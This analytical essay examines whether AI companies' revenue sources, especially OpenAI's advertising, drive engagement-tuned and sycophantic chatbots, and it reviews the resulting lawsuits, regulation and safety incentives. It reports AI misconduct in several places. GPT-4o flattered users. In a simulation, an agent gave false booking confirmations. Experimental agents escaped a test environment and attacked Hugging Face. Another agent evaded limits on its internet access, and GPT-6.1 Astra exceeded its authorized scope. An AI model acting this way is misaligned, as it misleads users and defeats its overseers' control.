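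On 16 January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* that it would show ads only to adults on its free plan and its $8-a-month Go plan. It promised that advertisers would not influence ChatGPT's answers or see people's conversations. It also said, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February. People on the free plan could refuse ads in exchange for fewer free messages a day, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). This suggests that OpenAI regards messages from people who neither pay nor see ads as a cost to limit, as we would expect from the example above. In March the company reported that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust, but it hasn't published those measures.

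By October, OpenAI was showing ads in ChatGPT in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns (Reuters, *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*). In September it had begun testing Sponsored Agents, which let users who click an ad talk to a chatbot representing the advertiser. An analyst at the research firm Emarketer told Reuters that the $1 billion rate was both incredibly impressive and terribly disappointing, because OpenAI might miss its 2026 target of $2.5 billion (*Werbegeschäft von OpenAI wächst*). However, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) cites a Fortune report that the company was on course to book the $2.5 billion.

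Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of ads. Its *Claude is a space to think* gives the example of a user who mentions having trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would explore causes such as stress or habits, while one with ads would also have to consider whether it could sell the user something. Anthropic argues that even ads kept separate from Claude's answers would create an incentive to optimize for how long people use Claude and how often they return, even though the most useful conversation might be a short one.

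Anthropic and OpenAI both say they don't want to maximize the time people spend with their products. They disagree about whether a company that sells ads can keep to that. Anthropic thinks advertising incentives tend to grow once a company's revenue targets depend on ads. OpenAI's ads have expanded from a test in one country to 89 countries and new formats in under nine months. But OpenAI had said from the start that it would develop new formats, and the expansion isn't evidence that ads have changed ChatGPT's answers.

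Anthropic's subscriptions also give it some incentive to optimize for engagement, since people eventually cancel if they stop using the product. But the company presents this incentive as a problem with advertising.

Refusing ads has probably cost Anthropic little so far. Its revenue was $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, so even an advertising business as large as OpenAI's would have added only about 3%, and Anthropic has far fewer consumers to show ads to. The refusal has also served as marketing. During the Super Bowl in February, Anthropic ran commercials mocking the idea of chatbots with ads. According to AdExchanger's *In OpenAI’s Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third*, daily downloads of Claude rose from about 63,000 in January to a peak of about 225,000 in mid-February. Some of the new users may not have cared about ads and may have tried Claude only because the commercials reached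 so many people. Still, the refusal doesn't look costly enough to count against the capital-accumulation account. Anthropic has also left itself free to reconsider, promising only to explain its reasons if it does.

### Does the source of revenue change the chatbot?

The contrast between the two companies fits the prediction that behaviour varies with the source of revenue. The company with the larger consumer business had the more notorious case of flattery and now sells ads, while the company that earns most of its revenue from business customers rejects ads. But comparing two companies can't establish a cause, especially when they differ in many other ways.

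For example, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, like Flourish. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust run by people without a financial stake can elect most of its board. These arrangements could make the company less responsive to investors who want faster growth. Anthropic had also developed a test for sycophancy by 2022, when it had hardly any revenue. Its founders may have been wary of engagement from the start and chosen a business in which it mattered less. Their attitude would then explain both the company's source of revenue and the design of its products.

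Comparisons across more companies give the prediction little support. The slant towards users that Conlon and Schwardmann found in all 54 models could mean that revenue has little influence, or that almost every company benefits from a pleasant chatbot.

Comparing a company before and after it changes its business avoids some of these problems. ChatGPT's worst flattery came in April 2025, ten months before it carried any ads, so a need to fill advertising space can't have been the direct cause. OpenAI also cut back on teasers a month after the ads began, whereas a simple theory that ads lead companies to prolong conversations would have predicted more. But a single change so soon after the launch is weak evidence, and OpenAI may have been especially careful while critics were watching.

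Researchers could test whether advertising leads ChatGPT to encourage users to keep talking by sending the same messages from accounts with and without ads, or from countries that got ads at different times. If this behavior increased only where ChatGPT carried ads, that would be good evidence that advertising was responsible. But if OpenAI trained one model for everybody, advertising could change ChatGPT everywhere at once, and this comparison would miss it.

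### Engagement as a means to capability

A defender of the race explanation can accept that companies want revenue but deny that it is their ultimate goal. On this view, called the funding reading here, companies tune their products for engagement because users supply money and data for better models, and the company with the best model wins the capability race.

OpenAI's statements give some support to the idea that ad revenue helps fund the capability race. When OpenAI began testing ads, it said the money would help it keep improving the intelligence and capabilities it offers. Benji Shomair, who is in charge of making money from ChatGPT, told an industry conference that the company's mission "actually requires [us] to build an ad business", although he was talking about making AI available to people who won't pay for it.

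The argument is stronger about money than about data. OpenAI had tens of billions of dollars a year in revenue by mid-2026, and until July more of it came from consumers than from businesses. That money could plausibly pay for research. But training GPT-4o on users' choices reportedly did little to improve its reasoning, so at least some data from engaged users trains a model more to please them than to solve problems.

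A frontier company can fund itself without relying on engagement. Anthropic competes with OpenAI while earning most of its revenue from businesses. It has also raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI may depend on consumers mainly because ChatGPT became popular with them before businesses knew what to do with it.

Engagement and the capability race could be related in two other ways. Work on engagement may take engineers and computers away from making models more capable, which would slow a company down in the race. Or companies may want capability because customers pay for it, in which case a more capable model is a means to revenue, just as a friendlier one is.

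The funding and revenue readings differ on what companies are ultimately trying to achieve. The diversion reading is about effects, so it is compatible with either. A company might tune its chatbot to pay for research and find that the tuning took up its researchers' time. The best evidence comes from times when a company was short of money, staff or computing power and had to put one aim ahead of another.

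### The "code red" memo

OpenAI faced such a choice in early December 2025. Google's Gemini 3 model had beaten OpenAI's on important benchmarks. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) reports that the Gemini app's monthly users rose from 450 million in July to 650 million by the autumn, while visits to ChatGPT's website fell in November. Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff.

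Schechner and colleagues report that Altman wanted to pause side projects such as the video generator Sora for eight weeks to concentrate on ChatGPT. He also asked for the "better use of user signals" described earlier. The reporters interpreted his memo as putting popularity with consumers ahead of the company's founding goal of artificial general intelligence. OpenAI denied any conflict with its research aims.

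If Schechner and colleagues are right, the memo supports the diversion reading. But the projects OpenAI delayed were mostly other products. According to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*, they included advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse. Postponing a shopping agent doesn't pull anyone off fundamental research. Altman also told staff that a new reasoning model, due the following week, was already outperforming Google's latest.

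Other executives described the code red partly as a push for capability. Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, said it was largely about improving the models faster (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says ‘code red’ will force the company to focus*). GPT-5.2 came out within days of his remarks and returned OpenAI to the top of many benchmarks. Fidji Simo, who ran the company's products, said the model had been in development for months but had benefited from the extra resources. The release fits all three readings, because OpenAI would have wanted a better model whether it was trying to win the race, make up for time lost on other products, or stop customers from leaving.

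The request for user signals is harder to explain as part of a capability race, since their main reported benefit was more daily users. The request could serve that race only through the money those users might bring to fund it. Revenue is a more direct explanation, because a consumer business depends on daily users.

OpenAI may have delayed advertising to protect its future revenue, even though Kahn and colleagues describe ads as a major source of revenue the company was counting on. A company that expects to earn money from its users for years will sometimes give up revenue now to keep them, and Zhang and colleagues' model predicts that it will do so when a rival improves. But the delay was short. OpenAI announced its ads in mid-January and was testing them by 9 February, although Google was still a powerful competitor. Investors' expectations may have mattered more by then. According to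 Search Engine Land, internal forecasts suggested that OpenAI needed about $200 billion in revenue by 2030 to become profitable.

A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and colleagues that if Google overtook OpenAI in "raw performance", that would "basically" kill OpenAI's API business, and that Google could destroy OpenAI's consumer subscriptions by giving Gemini away. This is one anonymous person's opinion, but it shows that at least one insider saw losing the capability race as a problem because OpenAI would lose customers.

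The memo as a whole slightly supports the revenue reading. Altman asked for both a more capable model and a more appealing one, and each could keep people using ChatGPT. He could also have wanted to keep those users to pay for the next model, which the published parts of the memo don't rule out.

### Missed targets and the turn to business

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) summarizes an April 2026 Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI had failed to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025. It had also missed several monthly sales targets in 2026 after Anthropic gained ground in coding and among businesses. Too many subscribers were leaving, and some people at the company worried that it might not be able to afford its computing.

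These setbacks fit all three readings. The funding reading would predict the worry about computing, because less revenue means less money to train the next model. An advocate of the diversion reading could say that OpenAI had been polishing ChatGPT while Anthropic improved at coding. On the revenue reading, customers were paying for capability, and OpenAI lost sales because a rival offered more of it in the areas businesses cared about.

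OpenAI responded by narrowing its range of products. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026), which draws on reporting by TIME, the company began winding down Sora and its Atlas web browser and moved resources to Codex, its coding agent. It also combined the Codex and ChatGPT teams. In July, its revenue from businesses passed its revenue from consumers for the first time. The missed targets can't fully explain the change, because Lightcap was already saying in December that he woke up every day thinking about business customers.

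Altman told TIME that OpenAI had made missteps and fallen behind "both in terms of product direction and specifically on pretraining", the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text. This is the best evidence for the diversion reading, since he admitted the company had gone wrong on products and research in the same period. But he didn't say one had caused the other. Kahn and colleagues mention rumours that several of OpenAI's large pretraining runs in 2025 had failed to produce better models. If the rumours were true, OpenAI may have fallen behind on pretraining because of a technical problem that more staff and computing power wouldn't have solved.

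OpenAI's turn to coding favours the revenue reading over the diversion reading. The company put more effort into coding when it saw that businesses would pay for it, and it cut a video app and a browser meant to appeal to consumers. Cutting products that might keep people entertained for hours would have been strange if engagement had been its real goal. The company seems to have wanted to grow revenue, and by 2026 better coding was a more promising way to do that than a more absorbing chatbot.

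The funding reading fits the turn almost as well, because a model that writes better code can help its maker build the next model. OpenAI would therefore have wanted one even if no customer had asked for it. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who read Anthropic's prospectus closely, concludes that the company's core business plan is to have its AI improve itself, and that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals otherwise. Capability appears to be a means to commercial success there too, but companies write prospectuses to persuade investors to buy shares, so one that wanted to build powerful AI for its own sake would still have to describe it as a business.

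Advertising helps distinguish between the two readings better than coding does, because a sponsored chatbot doesn't help anyone train a model. OpenAI kept expanding its ads while cutting other products. Ads supplied only about 2.5% of its revenue in August, and it reportedly planned to spend about $750 billion on computing through 2030. Five years of advertising at $1 billion a year would cover less than 1% of that. Ads make sense as a way to fund the race only if OpenAI expects them to grow enormously. A company hoping to go public by 2027 would also have wanted a new, fast-growing source of revenue to show investors, whatever it planned to do with their money.

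## What engagement-driven design implies for safety incentives

Companies have their own reasons to prevent a disaster that would ruin them. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, so fear of it can lead them to slow down even if they care only about profit. A chatbot that flatters people into bad decisions harms them one at a time, and its maker can keep earning money from everyone else. Companies that tune their products for engagement therefore lack this reason for restraint.

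### Who pays for the harm

Suppose a company is worth $100 billion. If a decision adds a 1% chance of a disaster that would destroy the company, it costs the company $1 billion on average. Now suppose the company's chatbot flatters 100,000 users into losing $10,000 each on bad business ideas. The users lose $1 billion in total, but the company loses nothing unless courts, regulators or customers make it pay.

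Let $G$ be the extra profit from the flattery, $H$ the total harm to users, and $q$ the share of that harm the company ends up paying for. The company comes out ahead whenever

$$G > qH.$$

If $G$ is $200 million, $q$ has to reach 20% before the company has a financial reason to stop. If one victim in 50 wins full compensation, $q$ is only 2%, so the company pays $20 million and keeps $180 million.

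Fear of disaster also only partly restrains companies. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms count only their own lost profits, and pacing would be easier to sustain if they also counted losses to society. In Gan's model, each lab bears only part of the danger that its own speed adds, so with three labs, each counts a third of it. But a company automatically bears some of the loss from a catastrophe that would destroy it, whereas it bears the losses from harm to its users only if somebody makes it do so.

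Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, ask why drug companies, which, like AI companies, gain by reaching the market early, don't keep cutting safety to get there first. The answer they find most plausible is that regulation, self-regulation, liability and market forces make companies in established industries pay for more of the harm they cause. These pressures stop safety from falling below a level that regulators and consumers generally accept.

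Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, expected these pressures to be weaker in AI. Consumers and regulators both struggle to judge how safe a complex model is. Some harms, such as a loss of trust in what people read online, are so diffuse that it is hard to hold any one company responsible. Flattery adds another difficulty, because people who enjoy praise could understand sycophancy well and still prefer a chatbot that praises them. In the standard theory of product safety, customers who learn that a product is unsafe avoid it or pay less for it.

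Askell and colleagues assume that companies care only about profit in order to analyse a worst case. They don't believe it, and they warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling. The same caution applies to the formula above. Some OpenAI staff objected to the flattering April 2025 update before its release, although no court or regulator had asked them to.

### Which problems can stop a launch

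The test results that can stop a launch are one sign of a company's priorities. Before April 2025, OpenAI's blocking tests mostly covered harm by malicious users, such as someone seeking help with a weapon. The company also checked how its models answered questions about suicide and health. It had researchers studying emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the launch process.

These priorities fit who would bear the consequences of each failure. If a chatbot helped someone build a weapon, its maker would face public outrage and perhaps closure. In early 2025, a company whose chatbot praised a bad idea faced little risk. But OpenAI probably didn't leave sycophancy out of its launch tests to protect engagement, because it also used its tests for deception and hallucination (stating made-up facts) mainly to track progress rather than to block launches, and made-up facts don't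 obviously bring users back. A test for excessive praise is also much harder to write than one for bomb-making instructions.

OpenAI later promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, including problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality. Indirect measurements or testers' impressions would be enough evidence to block one. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release, and promised to announce small changes and explain known limitations.

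There is good evidence that OpenAI kept part of this promise. It measured sycophancy in GPT-5, and in October 2025 it said it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models. Its release notes now describe changes in tone that it might once have made without mentioning them.

The evidence that personality can stop a launch is much weaker. OpenAI has not publicly identified a model that it withheld for flattering users. The teasers it cut in March 2026 had already reached users, so OpenAI either missed them in testing or didn't consider them serious enough to block a release. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, which shows that bad behaviour can stop a launch, but the reported problem was that the model exceeded its authority. OpenAI may have rejected flattering versions without disclosing it, since companies discard many candidates during development.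 An outside auditor with access to those decisions could check whether it did.

### Users who complain and users who want it back

In April 2025, public ridicule helped persuade OpenAI to withdraw a flattering GPT-4o update within days. Four months later, users were just as angry that OpenAI had taken GPT-4o away, and the company brought it back. Because a company's reputation depends on what customers notice and dislike, it can suffer from clumsy flattery but also from removing flattery that people enjoy.

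Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* quotes a statement by Idaho's attorney general, Raúl Labrador, alleging that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT put safety first. He says people then trusted and relied on it more, which increased engagement and brought in revenue from subscribers and advertisers. He hasn't proved this, but it is plausible that a company can gain more by advertising its safety than by improving it when customers can't check its claims.

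Scandals don't seem to have driven many people away from ChatGPT. Its use kept growing through them, and it has nearly half the American market, according to the lawsuits described in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). OpenAI might have grown faster with a better reputation, and losing the trust of parents or schools could hurt it later. So far, though, bad publicity has led to changes in particular models more than it has threatened the business.

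### What lawsuits can reach

Lawsuits can make a company pay for harm that most of its customers never see. Families brought the best-known early cases. According to Business Standard, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that his emotionally intimate relationship with a chatbot contributed to his death. In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility.

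In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed and treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design. The ruling gave other companies reason to worry, because tuning an app for engagement is a design choice. But Character.AI and Google agreed to settle her case and several others in January 2026, without disclosing the terms. The settlement set no precedent, and other companies can't tell from it what a harmful design would cost them.

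In October 2026, OpenAI argued in three suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that a chatbot isn't a product, and that chatbots aren't liable when criminals use factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). On 25 November, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* that the company had asked the court to dismiss the amended claims too. If courts agree that ChatGPT isn't a product, people harmed by engagement tuning will lose one of the most direct ways to challenge it.

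Newer private lawsuits link harm to engagement or reassurance. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group, helped bring a case in October over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib. The complaint says young people aren't equipped to handle a platform designed to maximize engagement, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026). The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer, allege that ChatGPT repeatedly reassured her as she reduced her epilepsy medication. OpenAI called her death heartbreaking and said the case involved an older version of ChatGPT. To win, her parents would have to show that ChatGPT reassured her and that this contributed to her death, but they wouldn't have to show that OpenAI wanted to increase engagement.

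On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, alleging that the company had put speed to market and commercial growth ahead of users' safety (State AG Report, *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that these eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. The states also cite its models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulated users to raise engagement and build dependency.

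The states mix the two explanations for OpenAI's conduct. Iowa's complaint blames an "insatiable hunger to win the AI race", while Idaho emphasizes engagement and revenue. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, combined the two when she accused technology companies of racing "to be the first or the biggest or to have the most users", as HPPR's *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts* (2026) reports. It hardly matters for her purposes which of these OpenAI wanted, so the suits are a poor guide to the company's motives unless they reveal internal documents.

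The size of the penalties will depend partly on how courts count violations. *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state is seeking $10,000 for each violation. At that rate, OpenAI would owe $200,000 if a court counted 20 misleading statements, but $1 billion if it counted 100,000 users who had relied on them.

The eight states also want the profits that OpenAI made from young users who came to harm, according to Geo.tv's *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). A court could order this without putting a price on loneliness or dependence. But taking away profits isn't enough to deter a company that expects to get away with it. Suppose a company gains $200 million by tuning its product for engagement, and there is a 30% chance that a court will take the money back. On average, the company keeps $140 million. To make the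 tuning unprofitable, the court would have to add a penalty of more than $467 million to the repayment.

Penalties on that scale are possible. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media and resolved claims by nearly every state. It also agreed to stronger child-safety measures, then urged competitors to adopt similar ones. Askell and colleagues' argument predicts this behaviour, because a company that has to bear a cost would like its rivals to bear it too. OpenAI, whose revenue is in the tens of billions of dollars a year, would find it hard to treat a settlement of that size as an ordinary business expense.

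However, most private suits concern deaths, psychosis and other grave injuries. They give companies a strong reason to handle crises better, and newer models do seem to respond better to users in obvious crisis. But few people would sue over a chatbot that wastes an hour of their evening or persuades them that a weak novel is ready to publish, so the suits give companies less reason to prevent these harms. State suits could address milder harms because states can usually seek penalties without proving a serious injury to each person. Since these suits focus on what OpenAI said about safety, though, the company could answer part of the complaint by changing its claims without changing the chatbot.

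None of the state cases has established wrongdoing. Bernard and Hendrix expected nine state courts to consider many of the same claims in parallel, and California's courts have combined many of the private suits into one proceeding. According to Levy, OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT, including break reminders, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on it. Most teenagers may well use ChatGPT moderately, but an average doesn't show how many use it late into the night.

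### Rules about disclosure and rules about engagement

Legislators can require companies to change their products without waiting for someone to get hurt. Most of the rules so far require companies to disclose that a chatbot isn't human and to respond properly when a user is in danger. The table covers the main rules for companion chatbots.

| Measure | What it requires | Does it limit engagement? |
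|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law, in force since November 2025 | Companies need a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They must tell users at the start, and every three hours in a long conversation, that the companion isn't human. | No. It covers disclosure and crisis response. |
| California's SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Companies must disclose that a chatbot is artificial if people might think otherwise, and have a procedure for suicidal users. Known minors get a reminder to take a break every three hours. | Only slightly, through the break reminders. |
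| US Federal Trade Commission inquiry, opened in September 2025 | Seven companies had to answer questions, including how they make money from engagement. | No. It collects information. |
| China's rules on humanlike AI, in force since 15 July 2026 | The December 2025 draft barred companies from designing services to replace social contact or make users dependent. It also required a reminder after two hours and an easy way to leave. | Yes, in the draft. |

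A three-hour reminder doesn't affect most people. A teenager who used ChatGPT for 15 minutes a day would never see one. It might help someone in a very long session, who could be at greater risk than most. But a company can comply fully with the reminder requirement and still train its model to bring people back every day.

An earlier version of California's SB 243 would have gone further by requiring companies to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from rewarding users unpredictably or encouraging greater use. Legislators removed that clause before passing the bill. The clause would have been hard to enforce because almost any improvement to a chatbot encourages greater use. It would have needed a way to distinguish a companion that begs people to stay from one that gives better answers.

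The Chinese draft tried to solve this problem by focusing on a design's purpose, so regulators would need evidence of what a company intended. Its requirement that users be able to leave easily is simpler to check. A regulator could say goodbye to a companion chatbot a few hundred times and count how often its replies discouraged leaving, much as De Freitas and colleagues did. The rules have already affected products. The South China Morning Post reported in July 2026 that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable customized humanlike agents ahead of the rules.

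The federal inquiry could make future rules easier to write. Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* links the inquiry to the concern behind Arizona's suit, which alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to simulate compassion and prolong engagement, including among minors. If companies had to hand over A/B tests, regulators could see whether a company had kept a version that increased use after learning that it harmed people. But an inquiry changes a company's incentives only if the company expects consequences. Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, told reporters that Congress had over 150 bills on the subject and that most hadn't even received a committee vote.

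### If companies agree to slow down

The most prominent safety proposals of 2026 concern the speed of AI development. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for companies to slow down so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk expressed support. In an open letter, over 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to back international work on the tools needed to pace development. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies from competition.

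Slowing down wouldn't remove the incentive to tune for engagement. In the extended version of Fudenberg and Koh's model described earlier, firms that pace themselves tune exactly as much as firms that race. In practice, they might tune more. In Gan's model, the common rule on research raises the share of computing power that serves customers from 45% to about 95%. The model doesn't predict what labs would do with the extra capacity, but a real company would want to earn money from it.

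Long conversations might also become more profitable. While a lab is racing, any chip it uses to talk with a lonely user could instead be training the next model. If the lab has agreed to train less, it gives up less by using that chip for conversation. In the earlier example, a heavy subscriber paid $20 a month and cost $30 to serve, so the company lost $10. If the cost of an answer fell by half, the company would make $5 a month from the same subscriber and have less reason to discourage heavy use.

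Companies whose models stopped pulling ahead of one another would have to compete on something else, such as price or reliability. Askell and colleagues use a price war as an example of competition that hurts companies but helps the public. However, a company could protect itself from a price war by making its chatbot harder to leave, and memory and emotional attachment both do that. An agreement to slow capability gains might therefore move competition towards the qualities that companion apps already sell.

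By contrast, the funding reading from the previous section predicts that companies that tune chatbots for engagement mainly to pay for the next model should do less of it once they need less money for training. The revenue reading predicts that investors would still want growth and that companies would look for it in their existing products. A binding agreement would therefore be a useful test. If companies then worked harder on retention, that would be evidence against the funding reading, though they might also be raising money for when the agreement ended.

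No such agreement exists yet. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September, is voluntary and sets no limit on speed. Gan describes its four layers as internal controls on models' capabilities and alignment, a team that checks the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The areas named in the accord include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. A company could satisfy controls in those areas and still release a chatbot that flatters its users.

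The auditors could still affect engagement if companies extended their job. In the earlier two-firm example, an agreement not to tune for engagement was hard to keep because neither firm could see how the other trained its chatbot. An outside evaluator working inside both companies could see how much weight each gave to user approval. But competition law might be an obstacle. Gan argues for treating safety standards differently from agreements on prices or output, and a joint promise to make chatbots less absorbing could be seen as a safety standard or as one of those agreements.

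### What flattery suggests about catastrophic risk

OpenAI released the April 2025 update because it gave users' reactions more weight than its testers' doubts. If a company overrules its experts about flattery, it might also overrule them about something that could kill a lot of people. The same executives may make both decisions, under the same pressure to grow. OpenAI later said it needed to be critical of numbers that conflicted with its testers' judgement.

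California's lawsuit of 16 November 2026 alleges a similar failure in more dangerous work. It concerns a July incident in which experimental OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI had "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that its agents were escaping. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI also told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blames a culture that puts "growth and rapid model development" ahead of safety, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

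Even if the state proves all this, the two failures differ in their link to engagement. In April 2025, OpenAI's user numbers favoured a release that its experts doubted. The escape of experimental agents did not make ChatGPT more appealing to users, so haste is a more natural explanation for the July attack, and race models describe haste well. The phrase "ignored or missed" also covers two different problems, since a company may need better monitoring if it missed a warning but has the wrong priorities if it ignored one.

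OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That may be a fair defence of its culture, but if every lab has the problem, one company's bad habits can't fully explain it. The cause is more likely something the labs share, such as competition or the difficulty of controlling these models.

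OpenAI's actions in September 2026 are the best evidence against generalizing from flattery to other safety problems. The Press Trust of India reported that the company paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around limits on its internet access. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. In both cases, evidence of danger led OpenAI to stop work that could have made it money.

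Fear of a shared disaster can explain both decisions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can sustain pacing when the risk is high enough, and a firm that is ahead may pause while its rival catches up. The attack in July gave OpenAI reason to think the risk was higher than it had believed. Its rivals had also just said they wanted to slow down, so OpenAI may have thought it was less likely to lose its position by pausing. But for a range of risks, the model allows both racing and pacing, so it could also have explained a decision to carry on.

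The commercial explanation, that OpenAI shelved the model because releasing it would have been bad for business, also fits. A business that gives an agent access to its accounts needs the agent to stay within its permissions. By July, OpenAI was earning more from businesses than from consumers, and it hoped to sell shares to the public by 2027. Another attack could have driven away customers and investors and brought more lawsuits. A voluntary and lasting sacrifice would count strongly against the capital-accumulation account, but OpenAI made this decision under heavy outside pressure.

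People at OpenAI may also have thought the model was too dangerous to release. Either explanation is compatible with that, because their conscience and the company's financial interest both favored withholding it. With GPT-4o, by contrast, the return visits favored release but the testers had doubts.

The inference from flattery to catastrophic risk depends on how customers experience the danger. If an agent deletes a customer's files, the customer will complain, which gives the developer a commercial reason to fix the problem. The inference is stronger for dangerous behaviour that makes a product look better, like the false booking confirmations that users rewarded in Williams and colleagues' simulation. A more capable agent might bypass a security control to finish a job, and a customer who saw only the finished job would be pleased.

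GPT-6.1 Astra's reported fault could have been of this kind, since an agent that exceeds its authority may also get more done. OpenAI stopped the model before public release, which it did not do with the April 2025 update. But nobody outside the company knows whether early users preferred the new model, or by how much. If they strongly preferred it, OpenAI's decision to shelve it would be good evidence that the company now lets its testers' judgment override data on user preferences.
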